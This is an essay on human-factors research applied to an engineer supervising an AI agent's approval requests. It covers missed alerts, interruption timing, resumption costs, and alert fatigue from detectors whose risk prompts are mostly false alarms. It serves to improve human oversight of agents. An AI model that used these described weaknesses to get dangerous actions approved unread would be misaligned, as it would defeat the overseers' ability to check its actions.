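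These scores are only relative (a probability can't be 3.50), and the ranking of the two weaker channels is sensitive to the weights. Doubling the weight on expectancy would put chat ahead of the terminal, 1.63 to 1.47. SEEV is also a model of vision, so scoring a buzzing phone like a flashing light goes beyond what it was designed for, and applying it to agent supervision is untested.

The value term applies to the channel as a whole, because the engineer can't know a message's value until she has read it. If a request to delete customer accounts arrives in a channel full of lunch plans, she gives it the attention she normally gives to lunch plans.

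### Missing what is in plain view

*Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, by Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, points out that an alert that stands out may still fail to capture attention, because this also depends on the person's task and the rest of the display. Guidelines for visual warnings, however, tend to concentrate on making them stand out. Psychologists use the term *inattentional blindness* for failing to see something visible because attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in 1999, people counted basketball passes in a video, and about half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

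In the simulator studies, some pilots flew with a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the intended route as a path to follow. They missed 55% of the most surprising events outside the window, compared with 33% for pilots without it. The display made flying easier to follow, but it also held their attention. An engineer absorbed in a well-made presentation may similarly miss surprising events outside it.

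Expectation also mattered, but only for events outside the window. Pilots missed 50% of these when nothing had gone wrong before and 23% after an earlier failure. They missed 41% of events on the instrument panel, which are closer to an alert on a laptop, in both cases. Wickens and colleagues found the lack of a difference on the panel surprising. They note that more of the first-failure studies used the highway display, which may have exaggerated the difference outside the window.

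They then extended SEEV to predict whether a person would notice an event. In this version, a simulated eye moves twice a second, and the event counts as missed if the eye hasn't reached it within 7.5 seconds. The predicted miss rates came within 14 percentage points of the observed ones in all six conditions they compared. They chose the 7.5-second limit to fit the data and had no other firm basis for it.

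The engineer has up to 50 minutes, so she has hundreds of chances to notice a prompt that stays on her screen. The pilots' miss rates therefore probably overstate the chance that she never sees it. Those rates may be a better guide to how often she would miss a brief signal, such as a single buzz.

### Using a sense that is free

According to *multiple resource theory*, also due to Wickens, people have several pools of mental resources, and two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pool. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, give the example of a driver, who can scan the road more easily while listening to the radio than while reading. An engineer reading code is also using her eyes, so a sound or vibration is more likely to get her attention than another box on the screen.

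In a meeting, her ears are busy. If her phone announced aloud that the database merge needed approval, she would have to follow two voices at once and would probably miss part of what one of them said. A short tone would compete less because it contains no words, and a vibration would leave her eyes and ears free. The theory therefore doesn't favour one sense in general. An agent's designer would need some idea of what the overseer is doing, which a calendar can sometimes provide.

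Other researchers argue that everything a person perceives or decides has to pass through a central bottleneck, whichever sense it comes from. If so, a sound can fail to register even when the listener is hearing nothing else. Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016) review evidence on both sides in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* and think both kinds of limit probably exist.

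### Alarms that go unheard

To test this, Causse and colleagues had 20 students guide simulated aircraft along a corridor on a screen and click on alerts from nearby aircraft. About every four seconds, the students also heard a tone. They had to ignore the ordinary tones and press a button for a higher one, which represented an alarm. They missed 28.76% of the alarms when guiding one aircraft and 46.21% when guiding two, but only about 2% when they only looked at a cross on the screen. This is *inattentional deafness*, the failure to perceive an audible sound because attention is elsewhere.

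The researchers deliberately made the task hard enough that people would miss many alarms. In an earlier, easier version, people missed about 6% of alarms under high load. The second aircraft also always arrived in the second half of a session, so tiredness may account for some of the increase. The alarms didn't count towards the score the students saw on screen. The experiment is good evidence that mental work can make people miss sounds, but it isn't good evidence of how often an engineer would miss them.

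Showing more surrounding aircraft on the screen made no difference to the number of missed alarms. Earlier findings conflict. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an experiment in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during a visually simple task and only seven of 28 did during a visually crowded one, but a later team failed to find the effect in four experiments. How hard the engineer is thinking about what is in front of her may matter more than how much is there.

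People can also miss a sound while listening closely. *The dual system model of distraction* describes a study in which listeners counted the drumbeats in a piece of music with an electric guitar solo in its last 20 seconds. Only one non-musician who was counting noticed the guitar, while more than half of the non-musicians in the control group mentioned it. An engineer following a difficult argument in a meeting may miss the sound of her phone just as easily.

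Pilots also miss sounds in a real cockpit. Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018), in *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, asked 13 pilots to press a button when they heard a certain chirp in their headsets during a flight of about an hour. Meanwhile, an instructor gave them simulated engine failures, diversions and low-altitude circuits. The pilots could hear the chirps even at full throttle, but they detected only 61.9% of them on average, with individual rates from 34.8% to 84.3%. The researchers excluded five other pilots for reasons that included equipment failures and too few misses, so the average may understate how well pilots detect the chirps.

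The pilots' estimates of the share of chirps they had caught were off by an average of 12.8 percentage points. A team that wants to know whether its alerts work shouldn't rely on asking the overseers, because they can't remember alerts they didn't hear.

People seem more likely to notice a signal they have heard before. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, 28 pilots each made two simulated landings with an alarm. All of them noticed it on a quiet landing, but 11 didn't report it or react properly when it sounded during a windshear, a sudden and dangerous change in the wind. Eight of those 11 flew the windshear landing first, so they had not encountered the alarm before. By the same logic, an engineer should hear an agent's urgent signal at least once before she needs to respond to it.

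People miss more signals when there are more kinds of them. The 60 participants in *Busy and confused?* listened for a target tone during a simulated flying task. With no flying to do, they missed 0.53% of the targets when there was only one kind of tone, 1.11% when there were two and 24.44% when there were three. With three tones and a heavy workload, they missed 68.64%. A company that gives every agent its own sound could easily have more than three.

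### Comparing sight, sound and touch

Researchers have compared warnings to different senses most thoroughly in cars. *The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers’ Response Time* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combines 308 studies from 60 articles. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If response times follow a bell curve, a *g* of 1 means about 84% of people with the warning respond faster than the average person without it.

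| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound against no warning | 0.98 | 0.34 to 1.61 |
| Touch against no warning | 0.77 | 0.22 to 1.32 |
| Touch against a visual warning | 0.74 | 0.11 to 1.37 |

Visual warnings gave no significant benefit over no warning. Sound and touch together produced faster responses than a single sense. Adding a third sense shortened response times further, but not significantly. The intervals in the table are wide, so it is unclear whether sound is better than touch.

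*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026) pools 19 studies of requests for a driver to take over from an automated car. This is closer to the engineer's case, because the driver may be doing something unrelated when the request comes. Vibration generally worked better than a visual signal, especially when the driver's other activity was visual, and adding signals to other senses could help further. Drivers often responded faster to vibrations at the hands than in the seat. A watch might therefore work better than a phone in a bag, though the studies didn't test that.

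In a simulator experiment by Weibull and colleagues, an ambulance came up behind each of 80 drivers, who had received either a spoken warning or the same words on the dashboard. Drivers who heard the warning delayed the ambulance by an average of 3.37 seconds, and those who saw it by 5.41 seconds.

People sometimes react faster to vibration or light than to sound. In *Vibrotactile Alerting to Prevent Accidents in Highway Construction Work Zones*, 17 people reacted to a vibration in 337 milliseconds on average, to a light in 443 and to a sound in 597. The standard deviation for sound was larger than the average, so a few very slow responses may explain the difference. A quarter of a second matters a lot to a road worker, but not to an engineer who has 50 minutes to respond.

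The share of signals that people notice matters more to her. *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi-sensory cues* (Hancock, Mercado and colleagues, 2013) measured this with 60 people who searched several screens for targets. Touch and sound cues together cut the number of missed targets by 86% compared with no cue. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using two senses instead of one.

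The benefit of signaling through a second sense depends on how often both signals fail together. Suppose the engineer would notice a buzz 70% of the time and a flashing screen 40% of the time. If the failures were independent, she would miss both 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6) and notice at least one 82% of the time. If she noticed the flash only when she also noticed the buzz, adding the flash would not help. Deep concentration can make her miss both signals, and a single mute switch can turn both off. Putting the signals on separate devices would at least remove the shared switch.

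Long and colleagues' trial of their dashboard is the closest test with coding agents. However, the dashboard's blinking cards were only one of several tools in the trial, and the developers were using the dashboard rather than sitting in a meeting.

### Notifications on a phone

*PATROL* cites a study in which people received about 64 phone notifications a day, or one every 15 minutes over 16 waking hours. An agent's request is just one of these notifications.

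People often deal with notifications quickly or not at all. According to research cited in *Samply*, half of interactions with notifications happened within 30 seconds. This figure covers only the notifications that people acted on, so it doesn't mean that half of an agent's requests would get a response that fast. Response times also don't show when people noticed a notification, even in a very large dataset. *Call to Action* (Stach, Mulansky and colleagues, 2024) calculated response times for almost 10 million notifications from 922 users, but someone who sees a message at once and opens it an hour later has the same response time as someone who takes an hour to see it.

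People may check a silenced phone sooner than we might expect. In a small 2014 study of 15 phone users, Martin Pielot and colleagues found that people typically viewed notifications within minutes, whether or not the phone was silent. One explanation, based on SEEV, is that muting removes salience but not expectancy, so people who expect messages keep checking. But some delays could still be much longer, such as during a long meeting where checking a phone would be rude, and the agent may need an answer during that time.

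The way people mute their phones is a bigger problem for agents. *Samply* also cites evidence that people rarely change settings for individual apps and prefer to switch the whole phone between ring, vibrate and silent. If a noisy group chat annoys the engineer before her meeting, she will probably silence the whole phone, including the agent.

Who sends a message also matters. *PersoNo* (2025) examines notifications in mixed-reality headsets, which add digital images to the wearer's view of the room. Eight participants said they favoured messages from their supervisors, and eight said they often ignored group notifications. Fourteen described different notification rules for different activities. One participant responded somewhat randomly to important messages to avoid seeming constantly available. These are self-reports about using an unusual device, but *PATROL* also reports that people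 attend to personal notifications faster and more often than to mass ones.

We don't know how people will come to treat messages from an agent. It isn't their supervisor, and few people will worry about offending it. Still, a request addressed to the engineer by name seems more likely to get her attention than one posted in a channel for the whole database team.

### A signal for urgent requests

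All of this favours reserving one channel for requests where a late answer would do serious harm. The agent could phone the engineer about the merge and leave its question about column names in the chat. If every call has been worth taking, she has good reason to answer the next one. Weibull and colleagues similarly advise that cars use multisensory warnings only for the most urgent dangers, such as an imminent collision.

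An engineer should also be able to learn something about the waiting task from the signal itself, before she turns to it. Hameed, Ferris and colleagues tested lights and vibrations that conveyed how important a waiting task was and how long it would take, in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*. With such a code, she could judge from the buzz alone whether to leave the room. The code has to be simple, given how badly people did with three tones. A busy person may be able to use only two levels, one for "soon" and one for "now".

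A reserved channel works partly because its signal is rare, but the rarer the signal, the less the engineer expects it, which lowers its score in the SEEV model of attention. An occasional test call would keep the signal familiar, but too many would make it routine. Urgent calls also become common if agents overrate the urgency of their requests, and the repetition weakens her response.

The engineer can also switch the signal off. Louder alarms seem more urgent but are also more annoying, and *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* notes that many pilots try to silence an alarm before working out what it means. Vibration may be better, since Weibull and colleagues cite evidence that it can add urgency without adding annoyance. On a phone, the engineer may be able to let the agent's calls through while everything else is silent, but a few needless calls during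 meetings could lead her to withdraw that exception.

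## When to interrupt, and what it costs to resume

After the engineer notices the agent's request, she still has to turn away from the meeting and later return to it. The agent can influence both steps by choosing when to interrupt.

### The timeline of an interruption

In the worked example, the alert reached the engineer's phone at 2:12. Suppose that she rejoins the discussion two minutes after sending her decision.

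| Time | What happens | Period that begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2:12 | Her phone receives the alert | Interruption lag (31 minutes) |
| 2:37 | She sees it | |
| 2:43 | She opens the request | The interruption itself (11 minutes) |
| 2:54 | She sends her decision and looks up | Resumption lag (2 minutes) |
| 2:56 | She asks a question about the current slide | |

*Interruption lag* is the time from an alert until the person turns to the interrupting task. *Resumption lag* is the time from the end of the interruption until the person's first action on the original task. A long interruption lag mostly delays the waiting agent, while a long resumption lag delays the engineer's own work.

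She doesn't learn of the request until 25 minutes into the interruption lag, so she has only the last six minutes to prepare. She can finish a thought or write down the question she was about to ask, which might save her more time later than it takes now.

### Why people lose their place

The most common explanation of what happens to the suspended task comes from *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002). A goal here is a mental representation of an intention, such as "ask about the budget after this slide". Altmann and Trafton argue that goals are ordinary memories that fade and interfere with each other, and that the most active goal directs what the person does next. Earlier theories often treated goals as a stack, in which finishing the top goal brings back the one below it intact.

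They give the activation of a goal as

*m* = ln(*n*/√*T*)

where *n* is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and *T* is its age in seconds. Their simulation assumes that people can bring a goal to mind once every tenth of a second, so two seconds of concentration make *n* equal to 20. At the end of those two seconds, the activation is ln(20/√2), or 2.65. If the engineer then doesn't think about her budget question at all, its activation falls to 1.96 when the goal is eight seconds old and 1.26 when it is 32 seconds old. The first six seconds away weaken the goal as much as the next 24.

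The activation reaches zero after 400 seconds. In the model, a memory below zero can't be retrieved unless something revives it. The engineer spends 11 minutes (660 seconds) on the merge, so she is well past that point if she hasn't thought about the meeting in the meantime.

A person can fail to recall a goal long before then, because newer goals compete with it. Suppose the budget question is 32 seconds old and she has just spent two seconds forming a new goal, to check a customer's address. The new goal has an activation of 2.65 and the old one 1.26. Activation fluctuates at random, so she occasionally recalls the weaker goal anyway, but the old goal normally needs a boost of at least 1.39 before she returns to it.

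That boost comes from a cue, which works only if the person had it in mind together with the goal before leaving the task. The slide she was looking at when she thought of her question is a good cue if it is still on the screen when she looks up. If a new slide appeared while she was reading about customer accounts, it is not a good cue, because she never connected it with her question. Cues also work better when they are linked to few other goals, so a note saying "ask about budget" should help more than a long to-do list.

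Interruption lag matters in this theory because it is a natural time to link a cue to the goal a person is about to suspend. Altmann and Trafton suggest that people could learn to respond to an alert by looking for a cue and forming this link. This was a prediction at the time, because their own test of the model used the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle in which people suspend and resume goals without outside interruptions.

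The theory also applies to the end of the interrupting task. People tend to forget small steps that come after they reach their main goal, such as taking the original out of the photocopier after making copies. An engineer who gave the agent temporary access to carry out the merge may forget to revoke that access once she has approved the merge and gone back to her meeting.

### Seconds in the laboratory

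Experiments on resumption usually take away the interruption lag. The screen changes without warning, and the person has no time to prepare.

Radović and Manzey (2019), in *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, had 65 people perform an eight-step procedure from memory in a fixed order. Each step was a simple judgement about a picture, such as whether a dot was black or white. The interruptions lasted 6 or 30 seconds. During them, people watched a series of numbers and responded whenever one matched the number two places earlier, which makes it hard to rehearse one's place in the procedure.

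People took 1,999 milliseconds longer than normal on the next step after a short interruption, and 3,651 milliseconds longer after a long one. They also resumed at the wrong step 6.8% of the time after short interruptions and 22.3% after long ones, compared with an error rate of one or two percent when nothing interrupted them. In real work, these errors would often matter more than the delay. An engineer working through a database procedure by hand can spare two seconds, but if she comes back at the wrong step, she may skip a backup.

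Radović and Manzey excluded participants who kept a finger pointing at the right key during the interruption. This is a very good way to keep one's place, but it meant the experiment was no longer testing those participants' memory.

The pictures in this procedure stayed the same while people were away, but the task in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (Labonté and Vachon, 2021) kept changing. The 110 participants followed five red dots among 12 moving dots. On some trials, arithmetic problems replaced the display for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the hidden dots kept moving. When the dots returned, they were all black, and people had to pick out the five that had been red.

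After longer interruptions, people took longer to choose their first dot and got fewer dots right. After 30 seconds, they found an average of 2.53 of the five dots, compared with 2.08 expected from guessing. People with better working memory (the ability to hold on to information while doing something else) were more accurate at every duration. People who were quicker at visual search (finding a target among similar objects) resumed faster after interruptions of 15 and 30 seconds. When the scene has changed, people seem to rely partly on looking at it again.

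For someone with average scores on the memory and visual search tests, one of the regressions gives about 55 milliseconds of extra resumption lag for every second of interruption, or about 1.4 seconds between the shortest interruption and the longest. The coefficient for duration in that regression isn't significant, but this doesn't show that duration had no effect of its own. The regression lets the effect of duration vary with both abilities, so the coefficient applies only to a hypothetical person who scores zero on the memory test and takes no time to find visual targets.

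A third experiment really did find no significant effect of duration. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, analysed data from 42 people who made six quick judgements about digits in a fixed order. The interruptions lasted two seconds for one group and four for the other. The resumption cost, again measured against the same step without an interruption, depended on where in the sequence the interruption came:

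- before the second judgement: 485 milliseconds
- before the third: 639 milliseconds
- before the fourth: 515 milliseconds

Altmann and Trafton's equation suggests one reason why duration mattered in one procedure and not in the other. If a goal is two seconds old when the interruption begins, lengthening the interruption from 2 seconds to 4 lowers the goal's activation by only 0.20, while lengthening it from 6 seconds to 30 lowers it by 0.69. Radović and Manzey also compared the same people's responses to short and long interruptions, which makes a difference easier to detect. Hirsch and colleagues compared two separate groups of about 20 people, and they acknowledge that their sample may have been too small.

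Before and after the interruption, the screen also showed their participants the order of the six judgements, so they had to find their place in the sequence but didn't have to remember the sequence itself. This may be why the interruption delayed them by around half a second rather than two seconds or more.

The engineer's meeting is more like the moving dots, because the discussion goes on without her. A note reminding her of her question helps only if the question is still relevant, and she may get more from a colleague's one-line summary of what she missed. If she had been writing a document instead, it would be as she left it, and a cue at the paragraph where she stopped would be enough.

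### Minutes in the office

Studies of office workers report delays hundreds of times longer. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. People who switched to an email alert took an average of 9 minutes and 33 seconds to return to any of the applications they had left, and those who switched to an instant message took an average of 8 minutes. They then took another 11 to 17 minutes to settle back into their earlier work. After 27% of alerts, more than two hours passed before they returned to the windows they had just been using.

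Laboratory studies measure resumption time from the end of the interruption, when the person has nothing to do except resume. The office workers in Iqbal and Horvitz's study often did other things first, such as reading other emails, writing replies and moving through several applications. Much of this was presumably work they needed to do at some point. Iqbal and Horvitz also couldn't compare this behavior with what the same people would have done without the alert, and everyone they interviewed said they regularly broke off to check email anyway.

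The best-known figure about interruptions, 23 minutes, is the average time people took to return to interrupted work, although it's known as the time they need to regain their concentration. It comes from research by Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, whose team followed 36 office workers and timed their activities to the second. In a 2006 interview with Gallup, Mark said that people resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. That average includes the interruption and whatever else they did before returning, but not the time they needed to concentrate again once they were back.

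*The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008) reports that people worked on an average of 1.92 other projects before they returned to the interrupted one, and that a typical stretch on one project lasted about 10.5 minutes. If the stretches in between were of typical length, other work would account for about 20 of the 23 minutes. The 23-minute average leaves out work that people didn't resume that day or that was interrupted in the last hour of the day.

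A designer who assumes that every request from an agent wastes 23 minutes of work is overestimating the loss, probably by a lot. But interruptions do more harm than the few seconds of delay measured in the laboratory. Mark's informants reported that getting their bearings again took a lot of effort. In a separate experiment on answering email, people who were interrupted finished faster, apparently to make up for lost time, so measuring time alone would have made the interruptions look beneficial. But those people also wrote less and reported more stress and frustration.

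The subject of the interruption matters too. Mark told Gallup that people called an interruption about their current project an "interaction", and that it could help them. If the engineer had been reviewing the customer database at 2:12, a question about duplicate accounts might have been welcome.

Iqbal and Horvitz found that people went back sooner to windows that were more than 75% visible than to those less than 25% visible. This would fit with a visible window acting as a cue, although people may also keep in view the windows they mean to return to. An approval prompt at the side of the screen at least leaves the original work visible, while one that fills the screen removes the cue just when the person needs to form a link with it.

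### Four ways to time a request

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, distinguishes interruptions by what decides their timing. Applied to the merge, with a meeting that ends at 3:00, his four methods would work like this:

| Method | What decides the moment | In the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The need for an answer | The request takes over her screen at 2:12 |
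| Negotiated | The person | An alert tells her that a question is waiting, and she opens it when she likes |
| Mediated | Software that judges when she is free | The software reads her calendar and holds the request until 3:00 |
| Scheduled | A timetable set in advance | The request joins a batch that she reviews every hour, on the hour |

*Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1998) tested the methods on 36 people. They played a computer game in which they had to save characters jumping from a building, and a second task interrupted them. The method affected how well people did, but no method was best for every purpose, and the more detailed predictions had mixed support. Altmann and Trafton cite this work as evidence that people can do better on the original task when they control the timing of the interruption, presumably because they fit the two tasks together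 in less disruptive ways. Altmann and Trafton also cite an earlier experiment in which control made no difference.

Negotiation lets the engineer choose when to respond, and she knows better than any software when her colleague is about to finish speaking. But she can put the request off for too long, so a negotiated alert should give the deadline and roughly how long the task will take, such as "needs a decision by 3:00, about ten minutes".

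The mediated and scheduled requests both arrive at 3:00, just as the shop's slot closes. Software that times requests only for the engineer's convenience will send them too late whenever the agent's deadline comes before her next free moment, so the timing must take both into account.

### Breakpoints

A *breakpoint* is a natural boundary between steps of a task. An interruption should be less disruptive there, since the person has just finished something and has less to keep in mind. Hirsch and colleagues cite studies that used pupil size as a measure of mental effort. Effort fell at breakpoints, and it fell further after complex steps.

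In their own experiment, the researchers expected people to group the six judgements into two sets of three, which would make the moment before the fourth judgement the best time to interrupt. People did seem to form these groups, because without interruptions they were slower on the fourth judgement than on the third, as though preparing for a new set. Interrupting them between the groups slowed them by 124 milliseconds less than interrupting them before the third judgement. But it didn't slow them any less than interrupting before the second judgement, when they had only one completed step to remember. The best moment may sometimes be right after the person has started, before they have much to remember.

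Hirsch and colleagues offer two explanations for the saving. Finishing a whole group may itself remind people what comes next. Or they may work out their place from what they see on the screen, which may be easier at the start of a group.

Radović and Manzey found a larger benefit. They taught about half of their participants the eight steps with an acronym made of two German words, WORT and KLAU. These participants resumed in 1,765 milliseconds when interrupted between the two words and 2,710 milliseconds when interrupted elsewhere. The others, who had no acronym to divide the procedure, showed no significant difference. With 30-second interruptions, participants across both groups made fewer order errors at the midpoint (17.0%) than elsewhere (24.0%).

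Interrupting at breakpoints may also have benefits besides speed. Hirsch and colleagues describe an earlier study in which volunteers watched videos of tasks and marked the boundaries. The researchers then interrupted other people at those points. Good timing didn't help people resume their tasks, but it did make them less annoyed and frustrated. This matters when the overseer can mute the agent.

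People also make their own breakpoints by finishing a small piece of work before they switch. Iqbal and Horvitz's participants finished 0.78 paragraphs a minute in the five minutes before an alert, and 12.8 a minute between an email alert and an immediate switch to the inbox. This gap lasted only about two seconds, so people finished a paragraph before perhaps four in ten of these switches. (The software counted presses of the return key, which are only a rough sign of a finished paragraph.) Someone who can finish a sentence before turning to a request gets part of the benefit of a breakpoint without software having to detect one.

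How long an agent has to wait depends on the kind of breakpoint. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people switched applications after less than a minute on average. The office workers Mark studied changed activity about every three minutes and project about every 10.5. If every stretch on a project lasted exactly 10.5 minutes, a request that came up at a random moment would wait an average of 5.25 minutes for the next project switch. The real average is longer because stretches vary in length and a request is more likely to come up during a long one. Formal meetings lasted 43 minutes on average, so waiting for one to end can use up most of the time an agent has.

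### When an agent should wait

Suppose that an agent has decided to ask and only has to choose between asking now and waiting for a breakpoint. It should wait if

*B* > *c* × *d* + *L* × Δ*p*

*B* is how much the person benefits from the better moment. On the right, *c* is the loss from each minute without an answer, *d* is how many minutes waiting delays the answer, *L* is the loss from missing the response deadline, and Δ*p* is how much waiting increases the chance of missing it.

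The studies of breakpoints don't establish how large *B* is. Suppose the engineer's time is worth $2 a minute. If good timing saves her about a second, as it did with the acronym, *B* is about 3 cents. If it makes her seven percentage points less likely to resume at the wrong step, and each mistake costs $50 to fix, *B* is $3.50. If it saves her ten minutes of wandering between applications, *B* is $20, but none of these studies showed that good timing saves that much.

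The table compares these benefits with the cost of waiting ten minutes in three cases. The probabilities and the cost of idle time are made up, and a missed slot costs $500, as before.

| Request | Expected cost of waiting | Wait if *B* is $0.03? | If *B* is $3.50? | If *B* is $20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about page layout, with no deadline and an agent idle at 10 cents a minute | $1.00 | No | Yes | Yes |
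| The merge, spotted at 12:15, with other work to do and a 0.5-point rise in the risk of missing the slot | $2.50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The merge, reached at 2:10, with a 40-point rise in that risk | $200 | No | No | No |

The decision is clear in the last case, because even a benefit of $20 would justify raising the risk of missing the slot by only four percentage points. In the other two cases, the decision depends on whether good timing prevents mistakes or only saves a second. If it saves only a second, the layout question can still wait up to 20 seconds, often long enough for the engineer to finish a sentence.

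These calculations assume that the agent recognises breakpoints correctly. If half the moments it picks are no better than random ones, *B* halves, but the loss from waiting stays the same.

Holding a request for ten minutes also doesn't necessarily delay the answer by ten minutes. The engineer didn't see the 2:12 alert until 2:37. If the agent had known that the meeting would pause at 2:30 and alerted her then, she might have answered sooner. But if the agent holds its request, she won't see it if she checks her phone before the pause. The agent can avoid this by posting the question quietly at once and saving the louder alert for the pause.

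A simple safeguard is to set a latest time for sending the request, whatever the engineer is doing. If she answers within an hour of an alert 19 times out of 20, and the shop needs the answer by 3:00, the latest safe time is 2:00. An agent that spots the merge at 12:15 has an hour and three-quarters to look for a good moment. If it doesn't reach the merge until 2:10, it is already late and should interrupt her immediately.

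With several agents, the latest time to interrupt has to be earlier. Mark told Gallup that people in neighbouring cubicles would listen for a pause in a colleague's work and then interrupt one after another. Agents that watch the same calendar for a gap would do the same. If three of them hold their questions until the engineer's meeting ends and each question takes her 11 minutes, she won't start on the last one until 22 minutes after the meeting.

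## Why repeated requests stop working

Earlier requests partly determine how carefully an overseer reads a new one. If nearly all of them were harmless, she has little reason to study the next. Designers can't easily prevent harmless requests, because dangerous actions are so rare that even a good detector mostly flags safe actions.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous. A detector checks each action and sends the overseer an approval prompt if the action looks risky. It flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones. On average, the overseer gets 4.5 prompts about dangerous actions and 49.75 about safe ones, so only about 8% of the roughly 54 prompts are for dangerous actions.

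This share is the *positive predictive value* (PPV) of the prompts:

PPV = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of all actions that are dangerous), *h* is the share of dangerous actions that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of safe actions that it flags by mistake. In the example, *b* is 0.005, *h* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05. Changing them one at a time gives these results:

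| Change | Prompts per 1,000 actions | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 8% |
| The detector flags every dangerous action | 55 | 9% |
| It flags 2.5% of safe actions instead of 5% | 29 | 15% |
| It flags 0.45% of safe actions | 9 | 50% |
| Dangerous actions are ten times as common | 93 | 49% |

Detecting every unsafe action would barely help, because most prompts come from the 995 safe ones. To make half the prompts worth reading, the designer has to cut the false alarm rate by more than 90%.

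Security analysts, who watch company networks for signs of an attack, have had this problem for decades. In one large operation, only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack, according to measurements cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

A prompt with a low PPV can still be worth reading. Suppose careful reading takes the engineer two minutes, at $2 a minute, and she recognises 60% of the dangerous actions she reads about. If a dangerous action costs $1,000, reading one prompt saves 0.083 × 0.6 × $1,000, or about $50 on average, for $4 of her time. If it costs only $50, reading saves about $2.50, and she would do better to approve without reading. But she may not be able to tell the two kinds of prompt apart until she has read them.

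### Three causes of a weak response

People who get too many alerts often respond to them slowly or not at all. Researchers call this *alert fatigue* or *alarm fatigue*, but Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, point out that the field has no agreed definition. The name covers at least three causes, which call for different remedies:

| Cause | How the response changes | What would help |
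|---|---|---|
| Habituation | It weakens as the signal becomes familiar, even if most alerts are real | Changing or retiring the signal |
| Overload | It weakens when alerts and other work exceed what the person can handle | Fewer alerts, or more people |
| Rational discounting | It follows the PPV, and stays strong for kinds of alert that are usually real | Fewer false alarms |

These causes can occur together, and an overseer who reads every prompt but doesn't understand it may look just as fatigued from outside.

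### Experiments on crying wolf

In the laboratory, people respond less to alarms that are often false. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reviews two experiments from 1995. In one, by David Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were real, but slowly when 25% were. In the other, by James Bliss and colleagues, 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were real. Most people responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real, a pattern called *probability matching*. About one in ten either answered every alarm or ignored every one.

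Probability matching is a poor strategy when the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are real, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). With the detector's PPV of 8%, an overseer who matched that rate would study about one prompt in 12 and miss about 11 in 12 of the dangerous actions the detector flagged. Discounting is only partly rational, since people may adjust in the right direction without considering how much harm a mistake would do.

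Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments of their own, with 256 participants and PPVs from 10% to 90%. When people had no way to check an alarm, most ignored a significant number of alarms if the PPV was 50% or lower. When they could check, this effect was much smaller, even though checking took time from another task. It stayed small when checking was more laborious, but it did depend on how much other work people had. An engineer should therefore be less likely to ignore a prompt that lets her see at once which accounts a command would delete than one that only asks for permission, at least when she isn't too busy to look.

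False alarms can also affect what people do when there is no alarm. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) suggested separating two kinds of trust in a warning system, and later developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. *Compliance* is acting on a warning when it comes, and *reliance* is not acting when there is no warning. An engineer complies with her agent's requests by giving them proper attention, and relies on the agent by leaving it alone when it hasn't asked for anything.

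*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and missed dangers reduce only reliance. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some students had no help with the gauge. The rest had an automated aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The aid prone to false alarms announced all 40 failures, but also gave 32 warnings when nothing was wrong.

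Students with this aid did worse at judging the gauge than students with no aid. They also steered worse than students with the perfect aid, even when their own aid was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. Each group had only about eight students, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But the aid did more harm than good even though its PPV was 56%, much better than the 8% in the example above.

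Outside the laboratory, the evidence is weaker. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood warnings, describes a long dispute over whether false alarms make people ignore weather warnings. Some researchers call the effect a myth, and one experiment found an effect too small to suggest that reducing false alarms would significantly improve compliance. People get storm warnings far less often than a developer sees approval prompts, so hospitals offer a closer comparison.

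### Drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may conflict with a patient's allergies or other drugs, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. Across 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Expert reviewers judged that between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides were appropriate, so a high override rate may only mean that the alerts were bad.

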